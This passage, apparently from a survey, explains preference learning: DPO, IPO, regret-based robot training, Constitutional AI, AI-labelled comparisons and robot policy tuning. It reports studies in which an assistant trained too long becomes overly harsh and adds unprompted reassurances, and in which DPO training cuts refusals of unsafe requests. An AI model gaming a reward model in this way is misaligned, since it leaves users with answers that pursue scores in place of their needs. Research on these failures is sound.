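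Finally, the loss for a pair is a single line of code, and developers can convert almost any other kind of judgment into pairs. Rankings and choices among several options convert directly. Graded scales do too, but they lose detail. Lambert notes that Bai and colleagues collected judgments on an eight-point scale and then kept only which answer the rater preferred, so "much better" counted the same as "slightly better".

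Roboticists in the same years used more computation to choose each question so that they could ask fewer. Their robots learned from one user who answered perhaps 15 questions, and a program might compute for more than a minute to choose the next one. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, gathered more than 60,000 answers with no systematic plan for which models' summaries to compare. Ziegler and colleagues noted that methods for choosing informative batches of questions would fit their setting but left them for future work.

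The difference makes sense given what each field wanted to learn. A robot that estimates five weights for one person can learn much of what it needs from a few dozen bits. Five hand-picked features can't capture the qualities of a good summary, so the reward model has to learn them from many examples. A company also sells the same language model to everyone, so it can pool answers and spread their cost across all its users. But people with unusual tastes get a model fitted to other people's preferences.

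### Buying comparisons in 2026

According to Lambert, developers of language models now usually buy comparisons from specialist companies. A fairly small contract costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Developers often discard much of the first batches while they refine the instructions, and hope to see their model improve by the fourth or fifth week. They have to book annotators weeks ahead for subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming.

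Timing matters because developers want comparisons of answers from the model they are training or a closely related one. As with the Atari agents, feedback on other behaviour can miss the current model's mistakes. Meta, for example, collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 rounds. If the training team isn't ready when a batch arrives, the answers soon become outdated, and Lambert estimates that developers spend millions of dollars on data that is never used in a final model.

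The format of the comparisons has changed less than the number collected. Annotators typically rate their preference between two answers on a five- or eight-point scale, and an even number of points rules out ties. Companies also collect feedback from ordinary chatbot users, who may see two answers side by side or thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It isn't always clear whether companies train on these clicks or use them only to evaluate their models.

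For some tasks, developers no longer need people to choose the better response. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. If a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with "g", a developer can generate one poem with that instruction and one without it, and mark the first as better. Many newer teams replace human comparisons entirely with judgments from other language models.

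Lambert writes that the balance between human and machine comparisons in the latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no openly released model comes with both its full set of human comparisons and an account of how its developers collected them. The largest recent public collections of human comparisons are in the HelpSteer series from the chip maker Nvidia.

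## 2022–2026: training on comparisons without a reward model

The reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT's training is often unstable, and the policy has to keep generating new answers throughout. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, that skips this stage. DPO trains the language model on the comparisons with a single loss function, much as one would train a reward model.

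### How the reward model drops out

Rafailov and colleagues start from InstructGPT's objective without the term for ordinary text. They write π_ref for the reference model, usually the one after supervised fine-tuning, from which the policy should not drift too far:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

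Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which the reference model gives 80 and 20 per cent of the time. The first has a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 0.2, and β is 0.1. The factors are exp(0) = 1 and exp(2) = 7.39, so the products are 0.8 and 1.48, and their sum, Z, is 2.28. The best policy gives the first answer 35 per cent of the time and the second 65 per cent.

With real text, nobody can compute Z. If a model chooses from 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of just 20 pieces. But the formula also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

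r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term, β log Z(x), depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so this term cancels when an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt. In the example, the remaining terms are −0.082 and 0.118, which differ by 0.2, the true difference in reward.

What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Let h be the change in the log-probability of the chosen answer since the start of training, minus the change for the rejected one:

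h = log( π(y_chosen | x) / π_ref(y_chosen | x) ) − log( π(y_rejected | x) / π_ref(y_rejected | x) )

loss = −log σ(βh)

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so h is 0 and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the chosen answer is 50 per cent. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 1, h becomes 3. With β at 0.1, the predicted chance rises to σ(0.3), or about 57 per cent, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55.

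For the prediction to be 73 per cent, h would have to reach 10. The ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's would then be about 22,000 times what it was before. In an answer of 100 words, this takes a change of only about 10 per cent per word.

DPO adjusts the policy most for the pairs it gets most wrong. A pair's weight is one minus the predicted preference, so it is 0.43 in the example and approaches 1 if the policy strongly favours the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could make the model's text degenerate.

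They also proved that, even with this shortcut, DPO can represent any reward function up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding such an amount changes neither the choices a reward function predicts nor its best policy. In principle, then, DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model should lead to the same policy. They can still produce different ones, because the data are limited and neither method optimizes its objective exactly.

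### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could plot the reward each policy achieved against its drift from the reference model. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at every level of drift, even when PPO had access to the true reward. A poor reward model can't explain PPO's shortfall in that case, so PPO must have failed to find the best policy.

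They then trained a 6-billion-parameter model on the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO's. The quality of PPO's summaries dropped sharply as word selection became more random, while the quality of DPO's was much steadier. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58 per cent of 272 responses.

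The result depends somewhat on how the judge is questioned. In the same contest, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47 per cent of the time when the researchers asked only which summary was better, and 54 per cent when they also asked which was more concise. They used the second wording for their main results because it came closer to people's judgments.

On news articles, which neither model had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36 per cent of the time and PPO's 26 per cent. For dialogue, the researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base model it was trained from, so they compared DPO with a slower method that generates 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well as this method or better.

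These experiments show that a much simpler method can compete with PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence that the simpler method is better, since PPO is sensitive to its settings and someone with more experience of PPO might have achieved better results with it.

### When every annotator agrees

When everyone prefers the same response in a pair, the Bradley–Terry model pushes the difference in reward between the two responses towards infinity. This causes more trouble for DPO than for a reward model. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that limited data can make preferences look unanimous when they aren't. If a data set has only one judgment per pair, the judgments look unanimous for every pair.

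A separate reward model gives some protection because, in practice, it learns only a finite difference in reward between two answers, and the drift penalty then limits how far that difference can move the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so to predict a preference of 100 per cent it has to make h infinite, however large β is, and the drift penalty loses its effect. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the lack of a reward model as the loss of an important source of regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely.

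In 2023, Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. Its objective replaces the reward with the probability that an annotator prefers the policy's answer to one from a fixed comparison policy. A probability can't exceed 1, so going from 99 to 100 per cent gains the policy only 0.01, which isn't worth much drift. The loss for a recorded pair becomes

loss = ( h − 1/(2τ) )²

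where τ plays the part of β. With τ at 0.1, the loss is smallest when h is 5 and rises again if h goes further. When annotators disagree about a pair, the two sides pull h in opposite directions. The table shows where it ends up under each method, with β and τ both at 0.1.

| Annotators who prefer answer A | Best h under DPO | Best h under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
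| 99.9% | 69 | 5.0 |
| 100% | no limit | 5 |

According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), an experiment on an artificial choice problem confirmed that DPO can overfit in this way and that IPO can avoid it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) still attributes DPO's over-optimisation to its unlimited implicit reward and presents IPO's bounded preferences as the solution.

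A weakness of IPO is that it trains every pair toward the same h, regardless of how likely the reference model is to give each answer. Suppose the reference model is 400 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the chosen one, a difference in log-probability of 6. If the target h is 5, the loss reaches zero while the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the general version of this result.

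Many other variants followed. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) groups DPO, IPO and another method, SLiC, into one family of losses. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which doesn't need paired data.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference h. If the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 1 and that of the rejected answer falls by 4, h is 3 and the loss is the same as in the example above, where the chosen answer became more likely. Several groups noticed that both probabilities tend to fall during training. Some other answer must then become more likely, and the loss does not determine which.

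In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied which responses gain probability when the preferred response loses it. They used DPO to train three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt, a statement to agree or disagree with in one word. When they trained the smallest model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85 per cent to as little as 1 per cent, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training the largest to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 99 to 3 per cent, but this was harmless because most of the lost probability went to the same word with different capitals or spacing.

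A simplified example shows how the score of "Yes" can rise after training on a comparison that didn't include it. A language model has a list of numbers for each word and scores the word by how well its list matches the model's current internal state. In this example, each list has one entry, for agreement, which is 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the state in the direction of the difference between them, −1 − (−2) = 1, which is towards agreement. This raises the score of "Yes" and lowers the scores of both "No" and "Never", but "Never" falls further, so the gap between them widens as intended. Whatever the two compared words have in common cancels out, and the small difference that remains can point in any direction, including towards a word with the opposite meaning.

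The same thing happened with whole answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. But its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

To remove the pairs that cause the damage, they measured how similar the two answers in each pair were in the model's internal representation and left out the most similar pairs. This prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen answer, as several other groups had proposed. IPO doesn't help because it also depends only on h, and it showed the same effect in the one-word experiments.

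The finding makes it harder to choose which answers to compare. Comparing similar answers teaches an annotator to make fine distinctions, and a reward model can learn from these comparisons too, but with DPO, similar pairs are the most likely to change the policy in unintended ways.

### Old answers or fresh ones

The original form of DPO trains a model on a fixed set of answers, often generated by an earlier model, whereas PPO uses new answers that the model generates throughout training. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters.

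The argument for training on fresh answers is that they expose new mistakes. If a policy trained with PPO starts to answer "Yes" where it should answer "No", it will soon generate that answer in training, and a low score will make the answer less likely. DPO trains only on answers in the data set. But PPO's scores for fresh answers come from a reward model trained on the same old comparisons. If these covered only "No" and "Never", the model's score for "Yes" is a guess, and if the guess is too high, PPO may reinforce the mistake instead of correcting it. The Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on frozen reward models failed in this way, even though they constantly generated fresh behaviour.

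Fresh answers are therefore most useful when the judge is reliable. To use them in direct training, developers can have the current policy write pairs of answers, have a person or another model compare each pair, and apply DPO or IPO to the comparisons. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* covers online versions of both methods. Generating and judging new answers brings back much of the work that DPO was meant to avoid. The problem with similar pairs can also still occur, because the analysis by Razin and colleagues applies to both old and fresh answers.

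In the original DPO experiments, PPO had fresh answers and additional prompts, but DPO still did better on summaries and on unfamiliar news articles. So fresh answers don't always give PPO an advantage, at least with small models and a task where the fixed answers came from a similar model.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with greater simplicity and stability. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) still call the procedure with a reward model the standard one and present DPO as the most notable alternative. Lambert reports demand for comparisons of answers from a developer's current model, which suggests that fresh answers are more useful. This demand isn't a controlled test, though, and it doesn't show whether developers should train on the comparisons directly or fit a reward model first.

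### What people judge in a clip of a robot

Leaving out the reward model is harder for robots because a robot acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next, whereas a language model gives one answer to a prompt and gets one score. A direct method needs a formula that connects people's choices between clips to single actions. Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards.

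Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, questioned this assumption. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal 5 steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other, two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, but almost anyone would choose the first.

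Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how much its actions reduce the best total reward the robot can achieve. At the start, the best possible total is −5. After two steps towards the goal, the robot has lost 2 points and will lose at least 3 more, so the best total is still −5 and the regret is 0. After two steps away, it has lost 2 points and will lose at least 7 more, so the best total is −9 and the regret is 4. If regret replaces the sum in the Bradley–Terry formula, 98 per cent of people should choose the first clip.

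In general, the regret of a clip is

regret = Σ [ V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) ]

where V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy can expect from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the total if the robot takes action a first and then follows the best policy. Each term is the advantage function that MacGlashan and colleagues used, with the sign reversed and with the best policy in place of the agent's current habits.

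The two models can also rank the same pair of clips in opposite orders. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and another shows a car that was about to crash escaping with a scrape. The sum model ranks the first clip higher because it ends before the crash, while the regret model ranks the second higher.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by having participants on Mechanical Turk compare clips of a delivery van moving on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and paid a small amount for each step. Participants learned these rules and drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After dropping those who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

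They measured how well each model predicted choices it hadn't been fitted to. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the sum-of-rewards model and 0.57 for the regret model. The two models typically assigned probabilities of 54 and 57 per cent to the choices people made, so the regret model predicted better but was far from a complete account of how people chose.

The researchers also learned reward functions from the choices. With about 20 to 90 choices, the regret model led to a nearly perfect policy more often than the sum model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had picked some of the pairs specifically to improve the sum model's results, and without those pairs it did worse than driving at random.

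The experiment also favours the regret model because the participants knew the reward function and had practised the task. The model assumes that people can recognise a good action, which is less likely when they don't understand what they are judging. It also assumes that they ignore luck, but someone who judges by results may prefer a clip in which a foolish risk happened to turn out well.

If people choose by regret but a program assumes they choose by the sum of rewards, its reward model learns an approximation of the advantage function instead of the reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the model learns the advantage function exactly, using it as the reward leads to the same best policy. This helps explain why the sum worked as well as it did in 2017.

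### Training robots directly on comparisons

Regret is hard to compute because it requires the best policy for every reward function the program considers. Knox and colleagues got around this by approximation, but only in small grid worlds. Hejna and colleagues reasoned that if regret already describes the best policy, a program can learn that policy from people's choices without working out the reward.

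They use a version of reinforcement learning that gives the robot a bonus for acting unpredictably. The best policy then doesn't always take the best action but takes better actions more often, and the advantage of an action follows from its probability:

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

where α sets the size of the bonus. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) puts this into the regret model. Leaving out a factor that discounts later steps, the score of a clip is α times the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in it, and the usual loss for comparisons does the rest.

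In the robot-arm experiments, the log-probability of an action was minus its squared distance from the action the policy would have taken. If these squared distances add up to 1 for the chosen clip and 5 for the rejected one, and α is 0.1, the scores are −0.1 and −0.5. The predicted probability that the chosen clip is preferred is then σ(0.4), or 60 per cent. Training raises this probability by moving the policy towards the actions in the chosen clip and away from those in the rejected one.

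DPO is the special case in which each clip is a single action and both clips start from the same state. The value of that state, V*, is then the same for both clips and cancels, as Z does.

Like DPO, CPL can fail to penalise a policy for choosing actions that nobody has judged. If people have compared only two of three possible actions in a state and liked them equally, a policy that takes each of those two half the time has the same loss as one that takes each 10 per cent of the time and the unjudged third action 80 per cent of the time. To correct this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected clip's score by a number below 1, usually 0.5. With α at 1, the first policy then has a loss of 0.88 and the second 1.43, so training favours actions that appear in the data.

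Contrastive Preference Learning tested its method, CPL, on six tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or picking an object out of a bin. The clips, each 64 steps long, came from mediocre policies, and a program compared them by regret. The main baseline, P-IQL, learned a reward model from the same comparisons and then applied reinforcement learning to recorded data. When the policy received positions as numbers, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When it received camera images, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks if every possible pair of clips was compared, but the two were about equal with only one comparison for every two clips.

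CPL also trained from images in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5, using networks with 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. PPO didn't consistently outperform CPL, even with 3.84 million additional steps of practice.

Because the program compared clips by regret, these results show what CPL can do if people choose exactly as its formula assumes. Hejna and colleagues also used data sets of 100 or 500 human choices that another group had collected for two simulated walking robots. The Preference Transformer in the table is that group's method, which also combines a reward model with reinforcement learning. Higher scores are better.

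| Robot and recorded data | Human choices | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, partly expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Hopper, partly expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Walker, earlier practice | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, earlier practice | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL won clearly on one data set and lost clearly on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect it lost because the single annotator followed rules decided in advance and may not have judged by regret. With so few human comparisons, CPL also still needed a learned model. The researchers first trained one to predict which of two whole clips the annotator would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs.

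The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested each policy throughout training and reported its peak average performance. Testing a policy 200 times takes little time in a simulator, but on a physical robot it would use up much of the time that direct training saves.

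## 2022–2026: comparisons made by models, and their use on robots

Developers now let language models judge answers in place of people, an approach Anthropic tested in 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers trained an assistant to be harmless without asking anyone which answers were harmful. Instead, they wrote 16 principles for a language model to apply. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

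The researchers wanted to save human labour and to have training goals that people could read. A person can read 16 sentences but can't work out what tens of thousands of separate judgments add up to. The goal is also easier to change, because developers can edit a principle and have the model label the pairs again.

### From principles to comparisons

The researchers started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which would answer harmful requests such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. They had it criticise its answer using a randomly drawn principle and then rewrite the answer, and they did this four times in all. They then fine-tuned a language model on the revised answers.

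The fine-tuned model then writes two answers to a request, and another language model reads the conversation, one principle and both answers, marked A and B. The label is the probability that this second model gives to each letter as its reply. The researchers generated 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied more than 40 per cent of the comparisons. They then trained a reward model and used it for reinforcement learning, as for InstructGPT.

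A model's label can be a probability, such as 70 per cent for A, instead of a plain choice, and these graded labels worked much better than plain ones. When the researchers asked the model to reason step by step first, it usually gave one answer a probability close to 100 per cent. Limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent improved the results. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 99 per cent corresponds to a difference of 4.6 between the two scores, compared with only 0.4 for a label of 60 per cent.

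Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than an equally helpful one trained entirely on human comparisons. But the two sets of labels rewarded different things. The human comparisons were collected when workers simply picked the less harmful answer, which was often evasive. For the final evaluation, the researchers told workers to prefer answers that explained a refusal. The result therefore doesn't show that the model judged better than people, but it does show that human comparisons can go out of date when the goal changes.

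Training for too long also caused over-optimisation. The assistant became too harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. Rewriting some of the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### The same pairs with human and machine labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran a fairer test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They took Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries and Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue, and had PaLM 2 L, a large Google language model, label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2 L's, and used each to train a much smaller language model.

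The order of the two answers influenced the labelling model's choice, especially when the model was small. Lee and colleagues therefore asked it about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. Human evaluators ranked the finished models' answers. The table shows how often they preferred the first model in each row to the second.

| Models compared | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
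|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between human and AI labels here is statistically significant. In the harmless dialogue task, evaluators rated 88 per cent of responses as harmless for the model trained on AI labels, 76 per cent for the model trained on human labels, and 64 per cent for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

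With the best prompt, PaLM 2 L agreed with the human label on 78 per cent of the summaries. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73 to 77 per cent agreement among people in the original project. The comparison favours the model, because they had kept only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident. The best agreement was 69 per cent for helpful dialogue and 72 per cent for harmless dialogue.

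The labelling model's agreement with human judgements fell to 63 per cent when it was as small as the model in training. Even so, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68 per cent of the time, not significantly less than the 71 per cent with the large labeller. A reward model can average out many random mistakes, but not those the labeller makes consistently.

Comparisons weren't essential to the result either. In another version, the small model rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those trained on its comparisons 60 per cent of the time. Rating every new answer removes the need for a reward model, but human annotators couldn't work fast enough to do it.

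### Two pictures and a sentence

To make the same kind of comparisons for robots, a model needs images of what the robot did. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used one as the annotator in PEBBLE, the method that rescores a robot's stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

The program picks two images at random from the robot's practice and sends them to the vision-language model with a goal such as "to open the drawer". The first prompt requests a description of each image and of any difference between them with respect to the goal. The second includes the model's reply and requests a 0 if the first image is better, a 1 if the second is, or a −1 if there is no clear difference. The program discards the pairs marked −1 and fits the reward model to the rest with the Bradley–Terry formula. Skipping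 the first prompt gave worse results on three of four tasks.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks. Four were balancing a pole on a cart, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. In the other three, a robot arm opened a drawer, pushed a ball into a goal or swept a cube into a hole. The limit was 20,000 questions for each robot-arm task. A person would need 17 to 28 hours to answer that many at the 3 to 5 seconds per answer that contractors took in 2017.

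The main alternatives also used only images and a description of the goal. One asked the same vision-language model to score each image from 0 to 1. Two others used the models CLIP and BLIP-2 to measure how well an image matched the description. Comparisons led to better policies than any of these on all seven tasks, and CLIP and BLIP-2 worked only on the pole task. In the drawer task, most of the direct scores were 0, so the reward model learned to predict 0 for everything. Comparisons avoid this because one image of a closed drawer can still look closer to the goal than another.

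The researchers checked the labels against the simulator's own reward. On every task, the vision-language model gave more correct answers than incorrect ones, and it was generally more accurate when the images differed more in progress. On six tasks, the robot learned at least as well from these labels as from perfectly accurate ones. It learned better from them when sweeping the cube, probably because the simulator's reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

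The cloth was the exception, although Wang and colleagues had switched from Google's Gemini-Pro to OpenAI's GPT-4V for that task because Gemini-Pro did poorly. They also made the robot arm invisible in the images, started its gripper near the object and adjusted the camera. These steps are easy in a simulator, but on a physical robot someone would have to edit the arm out of the images. The goals were also all things that a picture can show, such as an open drawer. Someone would still have to supply preferences that a picture can't show, such as how fast a particular owner likes her robot to move.

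Later work weakened the case for comparisons over ratings. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), ratings outperformed every alternative, including RL-VLM-F, on six of seven tasks. RL-VLM-F nearly failed on the household navigation tasks, and the paper attributes this to having only about 75 comparisons per task. As in the translation experiments of Kreutzer and colleagues, ratings may have the advantage when feedback is limited.

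### Ranking a whole list

Rankings also get more information from each answer. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) argue that there is no reason to limit models to comparing pairs. Pairwise comparisons became popular partly because people get tired and find it hard to rank several similar items. A vision-language model can rank five images in one query and do so thousands of times.

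To learn from such rankings, they use the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three images ranked A, B, C, the probability is

P(A, B, C) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)) × exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + exp(r_C))

Under the Plackett–Luce model, if items A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 1, A comes first with a probability of 67 per cent, and B then beats C with a probability of 73 per cent. The whole ranking has a probability of 49 per cent, compared with 17 per cent if all six orders were equally likely. With two items, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues instead split each ranking into pairs.

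Katkuri and colleagues tested both approaches on three simulated tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five images at a time. Every method received four pairs or rankings per round of training. The table gives the average success rate over five runs and, for methods that use rankings, the range across the three ranking lengths. The last row is a baseline that doesn't depend on the model's judgments.

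| Feedback | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings, Plackett–Luce | 74–86% | 40–54% | 22–41% |
| Rankings split into pairs | 83–89% | 44–52% | 7–45% |
| Pairs, one query each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, as in RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

In the drawer task, the best Plackett–Luce result was 86 per cent, below RL-VLM-F's 92. This contradicts the abstract's claim that, in every task, at least one length of ranking did as well as the other methods or better. The comparison also favours rankings because it uses the best of three lengths, chosen after the results were known, and the averages are imprecise, with standard errors of up to 22 percentage points. The only notable difference between Plackett–Luce and splitting rankings into pairs was in pressing the button with five images, at 26 against 7 per cent, and it was not statistically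 significant after correction for the number of tests.

Rankings showed no clear gain over pairs, although over a full run 728 rankings of five images could carry about 5,000 bits and 728 pairs at most 728. If the number of bits had been the main obstacle, rankings should have done much better. More probably, the vision-language model couldn't tell similar images apart, and a longer list contains more of them. The models were sensitive to the camera angle and struggled with scenes that involved grasping. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model that anyone can download, produced no successful policy in preliminary tests.

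### Tuning large robot policies

The robots described so far each learned one task from scratch. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead started from a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements. Such a model usually learns by copying demonstrations, so it never learns from failures. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) took OpenVLA, a model of this kind with 7 billion parameters, and trained it further on comparisons.

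Nobody, human or machine, looks at two attempts in GRAPE and picks one. Vision-language models divide the task into stages, such as reaching and placing, and mark the important points in the scene. A language model then writes a formula for the cost of each stage, for example for coming too close to an obstacle. The program scores each attempt with

score = λ₁ log π(attempt) + λ₂ exp(−total cost) + λ₃ success

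where π(attempt) is the probability that the policy gives to the attempt's actions, success is 1 or 0, and the λs are weights. It ranks the attempts at each task and pairs every one of the best with every one of the worst. Five of each would give 25 pairs. It then trains the policy on them with the loss from direct preference optimisation, summed over all the actions in an attempt, and repeats the cycle with new attempts.

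GRAPE thus returns to a reward formula written in advance, but a model writes the formula, and comparisons serve only to pass its scores to the policy. In 300 trials across 30 tasks on a physical robot, the average success rate was 50 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for OpenVLA fine-tuned on demonstrations alone and 39 per cent when the researchers applied direct preference optimisation to single steps. The paper's headline gains of 52 and 58 per cent appear to be relative increases. On familiar tasks with the physical robot, for example, success rose from 45 to 67.5 per cent.

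In simulation, Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the score at a time. Removing the success signal lowered the average success rate most, from 43 to 34 per cent. The rate fell to 37 per cent without the written costs and to 39 without the policy's own probability. Using the success signal alone, by pairing random successes with random failures, gave only 35 per cent. The researchers could also use the costs to change the goal. With a stricter limit on collisions, the physical robot collided in 30 per cent of trials instead of 53, and took slightly more steps.

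Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* that GRAPE's pairs are impractical outside the laboratory because both attempts have to start under the same conditions. For example, a robot that has knocked over a cup can't return to the moment before. In their method, a person watches the robot and takes over the controls when it gets into trouble. The program marks the person's corrections as good and the robot's ten actions before them as bad. As with TAMER, this may assign blame to the wrong actions, since some of those ten may have been fine.

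Because these labels don't come in pairs, Xia and colleagues adapted Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. Let r be the change in an action's log-probability since the start of the round, and z the policy's overall drift. Training increases

σ(r − z) for good actions and σ(z − r) for bad ones

so good actions become more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to the drift. The program gives extra weight to corrections that the policy still reproduces badly and to mistakes that it is still close to repeating. Half of each training batch consists of expert demonstrations, a quarter of corrections and a quarter of failures. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a physical robot that had to do precise packing.

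Other projects still use comparisons. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains policies directly on a vision-language model's choices. *NORA-1.5* (2025) and *VISTA* (2026) apply preferences to large robot policies. But in both GRAPE and the work of Xia and colleagues, the policy first learns the task from demonstrations, and feedback on its attempts only refines what it has learned.

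### When the judge is wrong

The main objection to machine labels is that the trained policy learns the labeller's mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robots, which scored videos of real attempts from 1 to 5. It gave 2 to a robot that had pulled a drawer fully open, and 5 to one that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was meant to put it on. A policy trained on such scores gets too little reward for success and too much for failure. The examples don't show how common these errors are, and they involve ratings, which may be wrong in cases where a comparison would be right.

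Comparisons made by models can also be wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the right label may depend on whether control of the object matters more than its distance from the goal. A two-dimensional image from a fixed camera may also lack the information needed to decide. For example, a gripper in front of a handle can look as if it is holding the handle, much as OpenAI's annotators mistook a simulated hand in front of an object for one grasping it. More labels from the same camera would repeat the mistake. Vision-language models are often overconfident, as *DAPPER* (2025) notes, so their confidence is a poor guide to which labels to discard.

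One safeguard is to use the labels only as hints. The work on reward shaping keeps a true reward for completing the task and adds a bonus for each step:

bonus = γ Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

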